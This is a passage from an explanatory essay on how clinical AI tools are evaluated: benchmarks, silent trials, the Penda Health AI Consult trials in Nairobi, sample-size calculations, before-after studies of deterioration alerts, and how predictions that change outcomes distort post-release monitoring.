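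The second condition is weaker than it sounds. If the true risk of serious harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 60 patients without a serious event, the risk could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and after 500 it could be as high as 0.6%. A study of this size also can't detect a difference in bleeding, since there might be only one bleed in a month, or none.

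The two PACS-AI models that reached R4 both read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates how strongly the heart pumps, and the researchers compared its estimates with ultrasound scans in 207 patients at two hospitals. It identified patients with clearly weakened hearts with an AUROC of 0.90. The researchers tested DeepRV, which assesses the right side of the heart, on 82 heart attack cases. With its help, cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72% to 78% and medical students' from 44% to 64%. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 78% of the outputs they reviewed as good. Kadoury and colleagues report no patient outcomes and warn against treating these ratings as a measure of accuracy, because clinicians reviewed only 15% of the outputs and looked more often at the surprising ones.

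A bolder design would let the AI treat patients itself, with physicians supervising it less at each stage. In a hypothetical pilot, an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so its worst mistakes should be fairly mild.

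These reviews record whether physicians agree with the AI. This is useful because a physician would probably notice if the AI prescribed a drug to which the patient is allergic. But if physicians object to 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, the agreement rate is 80% whether the AI was wrong all 20 times or made the better choice in half of them. Physicians may also approve a prescription they would never have written. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors gave up a correct answer about a third of the time when an AI tool contradicted it. Asking the physician to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would help. A photograph of each patient's skin after three months would help more and cost very little. Acne can clear up by itself, though, so the pilot would still need similar patients who saw a doctor instead, for comparison.

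Earlier stages of evaluation can also reward agreement with clinicians' decisions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child ended up having surgery, so a model could get a perfect score even if some of the operations it predicted were unnecessary. The sepsis label in Wong's study required staff to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, which leaves out any patient whose sepsis everyone missed. CathEF had a better standard, because an ultrasound scan measures the heart directly, but several more steps must go right before a correct measurement helps a patient live longer.

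### Trials and monitoring

Only a comparative trial, preferably a randomised one, measures patient outcomes both with and without the tool. A deployer would then adopt the tool if its benefit outweighed its harms and cost. The result holds for the version tested, at the trial sites, during the trial period. Such trials remain rare for language models. Rudzicz (2026), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI*, cites a count of 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 papers on these models in clinical medicine.

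Monitoring covers the time after that. The deployer logs inputs, outputs, overrides and whatever outcomes it can get, and looks for drift, meaning a change in patients, data or practice that alters the model's performance. If the results are bad enough, the deployer should repair the model or switch it off. But it can be hard to tell whether performance has fallen, because a warning that helps prevent the event it predicted looks like a false alarm. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of how hospitals oversee AI after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but contained little mature evidence from systems in routine use and no settled thresholds for acting.

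### Three sets of instructions

Several groups have tried to write the stages down. The proposal by Raman and colleagues begins with a BenchmarkCard, a form on which a benchmark's designers state what they assumed. Anyone thinking of using a model then compares each answer with their own setting. Raman and colleagues filled one in for the chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues, roughly as follows:

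| Question | The benchmark | Does it hold when patients use the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | No, patients describe their own problems |
| Do the cases give all the information needed? | Yes | Partly, since patients may leave things out |
| How many messages are there? | One | No, patients hold a conversation |
| Whose decision counts? | The model's | No, the patient decides |
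| What does the score measure? | Correct answers | No, the result depends on what patients do |

The first three rows are task assumptions and the last two are outcome assumptions. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the benchmark, then compare its card with the planned use.
2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of real patients' questions.
3. Measure how far performance falls on these data, and improve the model until the remaining gap is acceptably small.
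4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they could matter and how little existing research covers them.
5. Test the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials, and deploy once the gap is small.

In the chatbot experiment, the third step would have exposed the problems in the conversations, and the fifth the problems in users' decisions. The order is sensible because a chatbot should be able to handle real questions before anyone pays for a trial of it. The last step has a weakness, though, because it compares the model in use with its own benchmark score. If a chatbot scores 60% on the benchmark and its users also score 60%, there is no gap, but if people with a search engine score 60% too, the chatbot gives them no advantage. A behavioural study would miss this unless it had a control group, as a randomised trial does.

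Google's framework is broader and sets weaker requirements on outcomes. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google employees, divides a model's life into base model development, product development and monitoring after release. In each phase, developers judge accuracy, safety and usefulness with closed-question benchmarks, automated graders and expert reviewers. They choose what to test by writing out "critical user journeys", such as a member of the public checking symptoms or a clinician drafting a discharge summary. The main danger is a missed warning sign in the first journey and an invented fact in the second, so each product team works with clinicians to set its own passing marks. Silent trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts come at the end of product development.

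All three methods use human judgement as the ground truth. Monitoring would cover health outcomes only "ideally, and in the long term", because different organisations hold the data. A chatbot could therefore pass every gate and reach the public before anyone had measured a patient outcome. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, want the important assumptions about outcomes tested first. Google's approach does suit a model that people use for thousands of different tasks, since nobody could run a trial for each one.

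DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, has a much narrower scope. It is a reporting guideline for the first small clinical studies of AI decision support, the stage at which ten doctors try the warfarin flag. It lists what these studies should report so that readers can judge them, but it doesn't set a pass mark or specify what should come next.

These documents also differ in how much they have been used. Raman and colleagues have applied their analysis only to an experiment that others had already run, and they describe BenchmarkCards as "proposed but not validated". Google cites its safety report on Gemini 4 as a working example of the first phase. DECIDE-AI is an established guideline, and Kadoury and colleagues say that PACS-AI's logs provide the kind of information it requires. However, El Arab and colleagues note that trials of clinical AI still don't fully follow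 formal guidance.

### Should a benchmark ever justify deployment?

*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper by Zhang, Jeong and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that benchmarks should be used to identify candidate models, but that the decision to deploy one should rest on prospective studies. It also calls for policies that reward developers for clinical evidence. According to one version of the abstract, benchmarks often reveal very little about readiness; according to another, they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The stronger wording is defensible if readiness includes an effect on patients, because a fixed set of cases doesn't include the doctor's decision or the patient's response to it.

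A high score on a test used to choose candidate models says something about how they will perform, but it is useful mostly for comparing them. *More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed people who use AI benchmarks in research, products and policy, both in and outside medicine. All of them used scores to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure of quality. They more often treated a bad score as a reason to stop than a good one as a reason to proceed. One interviewee had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

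The harder problem for Zhang and colleagues is that their own evidence suggests some models with modest scores have helped patients. A developer who shortlists only the top scorers may therefore discard the most useful model. Llama 3 beat Command R+ when Bean and colleagues tested the models alone, but did no better in conversation with real people. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, suggests using benchmarks only to filter out really bad approaches, not to identify good ones. That seems safer. A developer could discard models that make dangerous errors on simple cases and keep several of the rest for the silent trial, instead of only the top scorer.

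### The cost of waiting

Evaluation in stages is slow. The first silent trial of the kidney model lasted five months and led to a second. Developers of language models may release two new versions in that time, so a hospital that insisted on all six stages would always be testing an obsolete version. Raman and colleagues propose a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that findings can still be used after a model is replaced. Some of the work carries over to the next version, and a deployer has to judge how much. For example, doctors will probably read a side panel about as often as before, but they might believe it less often if the new version raises more false alarms.

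Raman and colleagues respond to the concern about cost by arguing that a few samples from the intended setting are enough to test task assumptions, and that an assumption which holds allows a simpler study later. This is convincing for conversations but much less so for outcomes, where their own fifth step may call for a randomised trial. Shared infrastructure helps, as DeepRV could be added to PACS-AI, once that was running, just by changing the configuration. But each site first needed its own network connections and a cluster of powerful graphics processors, which a rural clinic is unlikely to have.

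The most serious objection is that patients go without a useful tool while researchers test it. If doctors in one region would follow 5,000 correct warfarin flags a year, and every 1,000 prevent 10 bleeds, a year's delay would leave 50 bleeds unprevented. These patients are easy to forget because nobody can count them. The calculation assumes that the flag works, however, which is still in doubt. A hospital that had released the kidney model after its excellent first test would have told every family that their child's kidney was obstructed. Early release can also make evidence harder to collect later, as it did for Epic's sepsis model once hospitals depended on the alerts.

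How long to test a tool before using it should depend on the care patients have now and how much a mistake would harm them. An AI that chooses acne creams can reasonably go through a quicker series of evaluations than one that sets warfarin doses, and a district with no doctor has more to gain from an imperfect tool than a teaching hospital has. A health system can rarely install a tool everywhere at once. If it draws lots to decide which clinics go first, the clinics still waiting become a fair comparison group for measuring the tool's effects.

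## Trials that measure what happens to patients

Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested one tool first in a small audit and then in a randomised trial. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. The tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to a language model, which checks for mistakes while the patient is still at the clinic.

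### The first version and its replacement

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024. Officers asked for advice by clicking a button in the patient's electronic record and choosing a topic, such as the treatment plan. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an early audit in which Penda's quality team scored the advice in 100 randomly chosen cases on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge the remaining case because it had too few notes. The team found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases it could judge, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

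But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice. Since the advice was already good, a better model would probably not have helped much. Penda instead changed how the advice reached officers.

The second version, released in January 2025, offers advice without the officer having to ask. When an officer finishes an important part of the record and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore, and a red alert covers the screen until the officer acknowledges it. Penda had first tried checking each visit when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed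 the threshold. After release, staff sat with officers at work and found that the replies were arriving too late, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

### Fewer mistakes in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At first, the visible alerts made little difference, and 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Managers then coached the officers who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and told each officer how they compared with the others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The study therefore tested the software together with coaching,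 peer help and feedback.

Korom and colleagues compared 39,579 visits (their abstract says 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. After the coaching began, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. In the first month, treatment errors had been only 4% lower, a difference that chance could explain.

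The physicians judged only what officers wrote down, and the tool encouraged officers to write more. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in the notes rather than the care. When Korom and colleagues had language models rate the visits, the apparent benefit was larger, with 21.5% fewer treatment errors in GPT-4.1's ratings. They suggest that notes written to meet one language model's criteria may also get better ratings from another. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

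The study found no clear effect on patients. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60% of visits had no follow-up answer.

Even the answers Penda did get were hard to interpret. Of the patients who the physicians thought had received an inappropriate medicine, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medicines were all judged appropriate. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients go elsewhere when they don't get the medicines they expected. If so, a tool that prevented needless antibiotic prescriptions could look harmful on this measure.

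### The randomised trial

A trial of the same tool began at all 16 clinics on 22 April 2025, four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes this trial as cluster-randomised, meaning that it randomised groups of patients instead of single patients. Each group was the patients of one officer. An officer who learned something from the tool in one visit would remember it in the next, so switching the tool on and off between patients would have made the comparison less clear.

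The researchers assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients by mid-July. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but did not help design or analyse the trial.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as having failed if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or had a safety problem, ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians who did not know which group the patient was in then reviewed each reported event. This outcome reflects patients' health much more directly than a rating of notes does, although a missed diagnosis or a bad prescription is a mistake in care rather than a health outcome.

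| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For rare events, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so the best estimate is about 23% fewer failures with the tool, but the data are also compatible with anything from 45% fewer to 8% more.

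The physicians again preferred the notes written with AI Consult. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found little change in the particular decisions they examined. Officers with the tool were no better at using antibiotics for fever or avoiding needless malaria drugs. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they saw, compared with 5.5% without the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

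Reviewers attributed none of the admissions or deaths to the tool. A panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These findings are reassuring, but they do not show that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. The odds ratio for admission or death had a 95% interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could not rule out a near doubling of the odds.

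### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Press accounts of this trial appear to contradict each other because they report different analyses. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* uses the raw counts, which give an odds ratio of 1.08, and reports failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) uses the adjusted result, a 23% decrease.

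The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. With only about six officers per clinic, chance can easily put most of a clinic's busy officers in the same group. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to have a treatment failure for other reasons, such as arriving sicker, the tool would look worse than it was.

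The table below combines the real patient counts from these two clinics with invented failure rates. In the table, the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 16.0 of 401 (4%) | 32.6 of 1,088 (3%) |
| Pipeline | 5.9 of 585 (1%) | 0.7 of 90 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 21.9 of 986 (2.2%) | 33.3 of 1,178 (2.8%) |

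In the bottom row, the tool appears to cause failures because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where failures were common. The adjusted analysis largely avoids this mistake by accounting for each patient's clinic and officer.

The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, and Agweyu and colleagues used it as their main analysis. But the adjustment changes the result substantially, and the result depends on only 196 failures, or about 12 per clinic. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are not 14 independent confirmations. Randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda had done a few months earlier, would have avoided much of the imbalance.

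### No benefit, or a small one?

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large is unlikely, since the interval's lower limit is 0.55. In absolute terms, the estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

The effect on patient outcomes could also be zero. Many people who visit a family clinic have an infection that will clear up anyway, so better care can prevent few failures. When the tool raised a red alert, officers fully followed its advice only 19.5% of the time and ignored it 23% of the time. The panel thought that 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Better ratings are weak evidence against a zero effect, since the tool can improve the notes without changing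 the treatment. In Kano, reviewers who saw only the notes were more impressed than the other reviewers.

However, several features of the trial could have hidden a real benefit. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could share what they learned, and a software fault briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Some of that group had probably also used it for weeks during the earlier rollout. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes. If officers in the comparison group kept these habits after losing access, the difference between the trial's groups would have shrunk.

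Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating too fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the cold might well have cleared up within two weeks, and a follow-up call would have recorded a success.

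A modest benefit seems plausible, but the trial is only weak evidence for it. Penda could still reasonably keep using the tool, because the model cost about 4 cents per patient and the group that used it spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. These figures leave out the cost of the software, training and coaching. They are also for GPT-4o, which is no longer one of the best models.

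### How many patients would settle it?

The number of patients a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the risk of the outcome without the tool and p₂ is the risk with it. The value of z₁ depends on how strictly the researchers want to guard against a false positive, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold. The value of z₂ depends on the trial's power, its chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. For 80% power it is 0.84, which makes the first term about 7.85. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs

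7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800 patients per group.

The difference between the risks is squared, so a trial needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large.

| Risk without the tool | Risk with the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.3% | 55,000 |

These numbers assume that each patient provides independent information. In a cluster-randomised trial, patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, because some officers are more skilled or work in poorer districts. Researchers therefore multiply the sample by the design effect,

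1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how alike the patients of one officer are, from 0 (no more alike than other patients) to 1 (all with the same outcome). Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per officer and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Even such a slight resemblance raises the number of patients needed by half.

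They therefore needed about 3,500 patients per group to detect a halving from 2% to 1%, or nearly 3,900 allowing for a tenth to drop out. Their target of 9,000 in total was above this. But detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take 16,200 patients per group, or about 32,000 in total. If AI Consult prevents a quarter of treatment failures, a trial with 9,347 patients had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

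Running the same trial for longer might not have been enough. As each officer sees more patients, m and the design effect rise, so each additional patient provides less new information. With k officers in a group, the trial can never provide more information than k/ρ independent patients would. For 50 officers, this limit is about 8,900, which is below the 10,800 needed. On the trial's assumptions, Penda would have had to recruit officers from other organisations or use a design that compared each officer with themselves.

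Serious events are even harder to study. About 0.4% of patients in the comparison group were hospitalized or died. Detecting a fall to 0.3% would take 110,000 patients in total before adjusting for clustering, or about 165,000 with a design effect of 1.5. PATH, the global health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, hired two independent academics to run simulations, and they estimated that detecting modest effects on rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000. The researchers did not extend the trial.

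A trial also needs more patients if clinicians ignore the tool. Suppose 3% of patients who take warfarin with naproxen have a serious bleed, and switching to paracetamol lowers the risk to 2%. If every doctor who sees the flag makes the switch, a trial of flagged patients needs about 3,800 per group, before adjusting for clustering. If half of them do, the risk falls to 2.5% and the trial needs 16,800 per group. If one in ten does, it needs about 450,000. Penda's coaching, which halved the share of visits with an unresolved red alert, may therefore have helped a future trial more than adding several clinics would.

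### Two trials on a larger scale

Screening programmes can run very large trials because they already invite thousands of healthy people and record results in the same way for everyone. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish mammography trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

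Interval cancers are a more informative measure than the share of cancers found at screening, because they include tumours that screening missed. That share can rise just because screening finds more tumours, including some that would never have caused trouble. For every 1,000 cancers in the comparison group, screening found 738, and 262 appeared later. If the two groups were the same size, the published percentages imply that AI-supported screening found about 950 and that about 230 appeared later. It therefore found over 200 more cancers, but there were only about 30 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the other 180 or so would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and diagnosing those earlier might still have helped. It will take many more years to learn whether fewer women die.

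The trial can still justify using the AI. Earlier results showed that the tool reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report. If women do no worse with the tool, a programme short of radiologists has a good reason to adopt it.

A cluster-randomised trial summarised by NEJM Journal Watch did find fewer deaths with a machine-learning system that used nurses' records to warn that a patient was getting worse. The trial covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients. By the formula above, detecting a difference of this size takes about 7,300 patients per group before allowing for clustering. The trial had about 30,000 per group, which was large enough for a design effect of about four.

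This is much better evidence of benefit than any test on stored records could be. But a 42% fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a system that only warns staff, so other hospitals should try to repeat the result before relying on an effect that big.

### When hospitals compare before and after

Hospitals more often switch on a tool and compare patients treated before with patients treated after. Nahass, Hanna and colleagues (2026, *NEJM AI*) made this comparison for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey. The hospitals use the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that estimates a patient's risk of getting much worse. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, explains that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 pieces of information. When the score passes 60 out of 100,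 the software sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. It sends no alert if the patient is already in intensive care or has triggered an alert in the past six hours.

According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for differences in risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. The teams responded in 37.5% of high-risk hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

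The study compared two periods, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from everything else that changed, although Pennic writes that it "proved" the alerts reduced deaths. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* (2024), a notice from an association of nurse leaders, mentions that the same hospitals had introduced a sepsis alert and begun to review deaths for lessons. Becker's Hospital Review adds that the hospitals were still moving to Epic's record system, with the last stage due in October 2024. The researchers think that staff training, greater awareness and the alerts probably worked together.

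The patients may have changed too. In the raw figures, the odds of death fell by 24%, so adjusting for recorded differences between patients removed about a quarter of the improvement. Unrecorded differences could account for more of it. For example, if nurses started checking patients more often, the score might have flagged more people who were only briefly or mildly unwell, and the death rate among "high-risk" patients would have fallen even if nobody's care had improved.

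The size of the effect is another reason for caution. An 18% fall in the odds of death means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays, while the teams responded to about 12 more patients per 100. If the extra responses explained the whole benefit, they would have prevented one death for every four or fewer patients seen. Earlier responses to patients whom the teams would have seen anyway could also have helped, but it seems more likely that the alerts explain only part of the fall.

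An alert threshold can provide a fairer comparison even without randomisation. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same index in 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients who scored just above the threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups should have been almost equally ill, and the same staff treated them in the same months, but only patients above the threshold triggered an alert. The alerts were associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest.

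This design addresses most of the rival explanations in New Jersey, but it measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, who may benefit more or less than the sickest. The outcome is also ambiguous, because the study counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad result, while in New Jersey more such calls were part of the plan. If an alert brings the ward's own nurses and doctors to the bedside, they may not need to call the team, even if the patient is no healthier.

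Randomisation would have dealt with all these problems, because new sepsis alerts, better training and a mild flu season should affect both groups about equally if there are enough clusters. RWJBarnabas tried the system at one hospital before extending it to the other ten, and it could have chosen the order of those ten at random. Ten hospitals would have been few for a trial, but randomising their wards could have provided many more clusters.

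### Which tools suit an outcome trial

The best candidates for these trials are tools meant to prevent a common outcome that occurs soon and that hospitals already record, such as a warning system for very sick patients. If 20% of these patients die and the tool might lower that to 15%, a trial needs only about 900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. Emergency departments should also be good places for such trials, but they haven't run many. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, examined 20 evaluations of AI tools in emergency departments and found that 8 had tested the tool live or prospectively and 7 had used only old records.

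A tool like AI Consult is much harder to test because it comments on everything from coughs to chest pain. Agweyu and colleagues say it is still unclear which outcome a trial of such a tool should measure. One solution is to enrol only patients who have one of a few conditions in which a mistake soon causes serious harm, such as pneumonia in infants. The trial could then be smaller, but its result would not apply to the tool's other uses.

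Another solution is to analyse only the patients for whom the tool raises an important alert. Researchers can identify similar patients in the comparison group by running the tool silently there, as Penda did. The effect should be larger among these patients, and in the 2025 study diagnostic errors fell by 32% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, compared with 16% overall. But officers who can see the alerts learn to avoid triggering them, so the visits that still trigger one may be harder cases than those in the comparison group. Researchers could reduce this problem by selecting patients using information that exists before the officer makes any decision, such as age, temperature and heart rate.

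Tools that only save time need trials about as large as tools meant to improve patients' health. A trial of a model that drafts notes would only have to show that patients do no worse. But if 0.4% of patients normally go into hospital or die, ruling out a rise to 0.5% takes about 63,000 patients per group, slightly more than detecting a fall to 0.3%.

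## Monitoring a tool that changes the outcomes it predicts

Few tools will get a trial of that size, so deployers mostly have to judge a tool by the records of patients whose doctors used it. Unlike the old archives, these records include the decisions doctors made after seeing the tool's output. They are still hard to interpret because the tool has changed some of the outcomes it predicted, an effect researchers call performativity.

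A prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts or help cause it, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra follow-up that keeps her well, which makes the prediction self-defeating. If a model predicts that a patient will die, staff may stop treatment and he dies as a result, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling.

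### A working tool that appears to fail

Suppose a hospital's warning tool flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would get much worse without extra care. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 50%. Staff treat all 200 and prevent 50 of the 100 from getting much worse. The records count those 50 patients as false alarms, so the measured precision is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

Other measures fall too. If 25 of the 800 unflagged patients also get worse, the tool catches 100 of 125 cases (80%) but appears to catch only 50 of 75 (67%). Its AUROC, calculated from the flags, drops from 0.84 to 0.75, and if treatment always worked, every flag would look incorrect.

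Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. In one simulation, the tool raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The measured share of cases caught was then off by about 40% of its true value, and measured precision by about 65%, although the model's predictions had not gotten worse. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain an effective model or switch it off.

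### A harmful tool that appears to work

Venovenous ECMO is a machine that does the work of a patient's lungs outside the body. It is scarce and risky, and *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that refuses it to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. Suppose the model puts 100 patients in that group, but 30 of them would survive with ECMO. Without it, only 5 survive, so the model's prediction looks accurate even though it was too pessimistic. If ECMO later improves, the hospital will not find out that such patients could now live, because none of them receives it.

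Of the 95 who died, 70 would have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts predictions like those for these 70 as self-fulfilling too, because acting on them changed how the patients died, and argues that such predictions stop doctors from learning. The records don't distinguish these 70 patients from the 25 whom ECMO would have saved. Models trained on cardiac arrest patients have the same problem when doctors withdraw life support.

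### Discrimination and calibration after release

Developers usually check a released model's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate patients who have the outcome from those who don't, as measured by AUROC. Less often, they check its calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match the observed rates. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that neither measure shows whether a model is helping.

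The analysis covers a very simple setting, in which a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one yes-or-no fact about a patient. Before the model's release, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose score is above a threshold, so care changes for exactly one of the two groups, those with the fact or those without it. The mix of patients stays the same.

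Even here, a model can harm patients while its discrimination holds steady or improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest, the people with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers:

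| | Alive at six months, everyone treated | Alive at six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| 100 people with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more people die, which widens the difference between the groups and makes the model better at distinguishing who will live. In numerical experiments that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

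Since only one group's care changes, a change in AUROC does reveal whether that group did better or worse, provided we know what doctors did before:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
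| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row and the warning tool in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this for reviewing models that hospitals released without proper evaluation, not for approving new ones. Its conditions rarely hold exactly, because doctors already treat some patients and not others before a hospital installs a warning tool, and most models use dozens of facts about each patient.

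They also suggest that their results may help explain why Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly in Michigan, since a useful model can look inaccurate when treatment prevents the cases it predicts. Prevention is unlikely to explain much of the poor performance, though. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. For a tool that catches 80% of cases to appear to catch only a third, treatment would have to prevent seven of every eight cases it flags.

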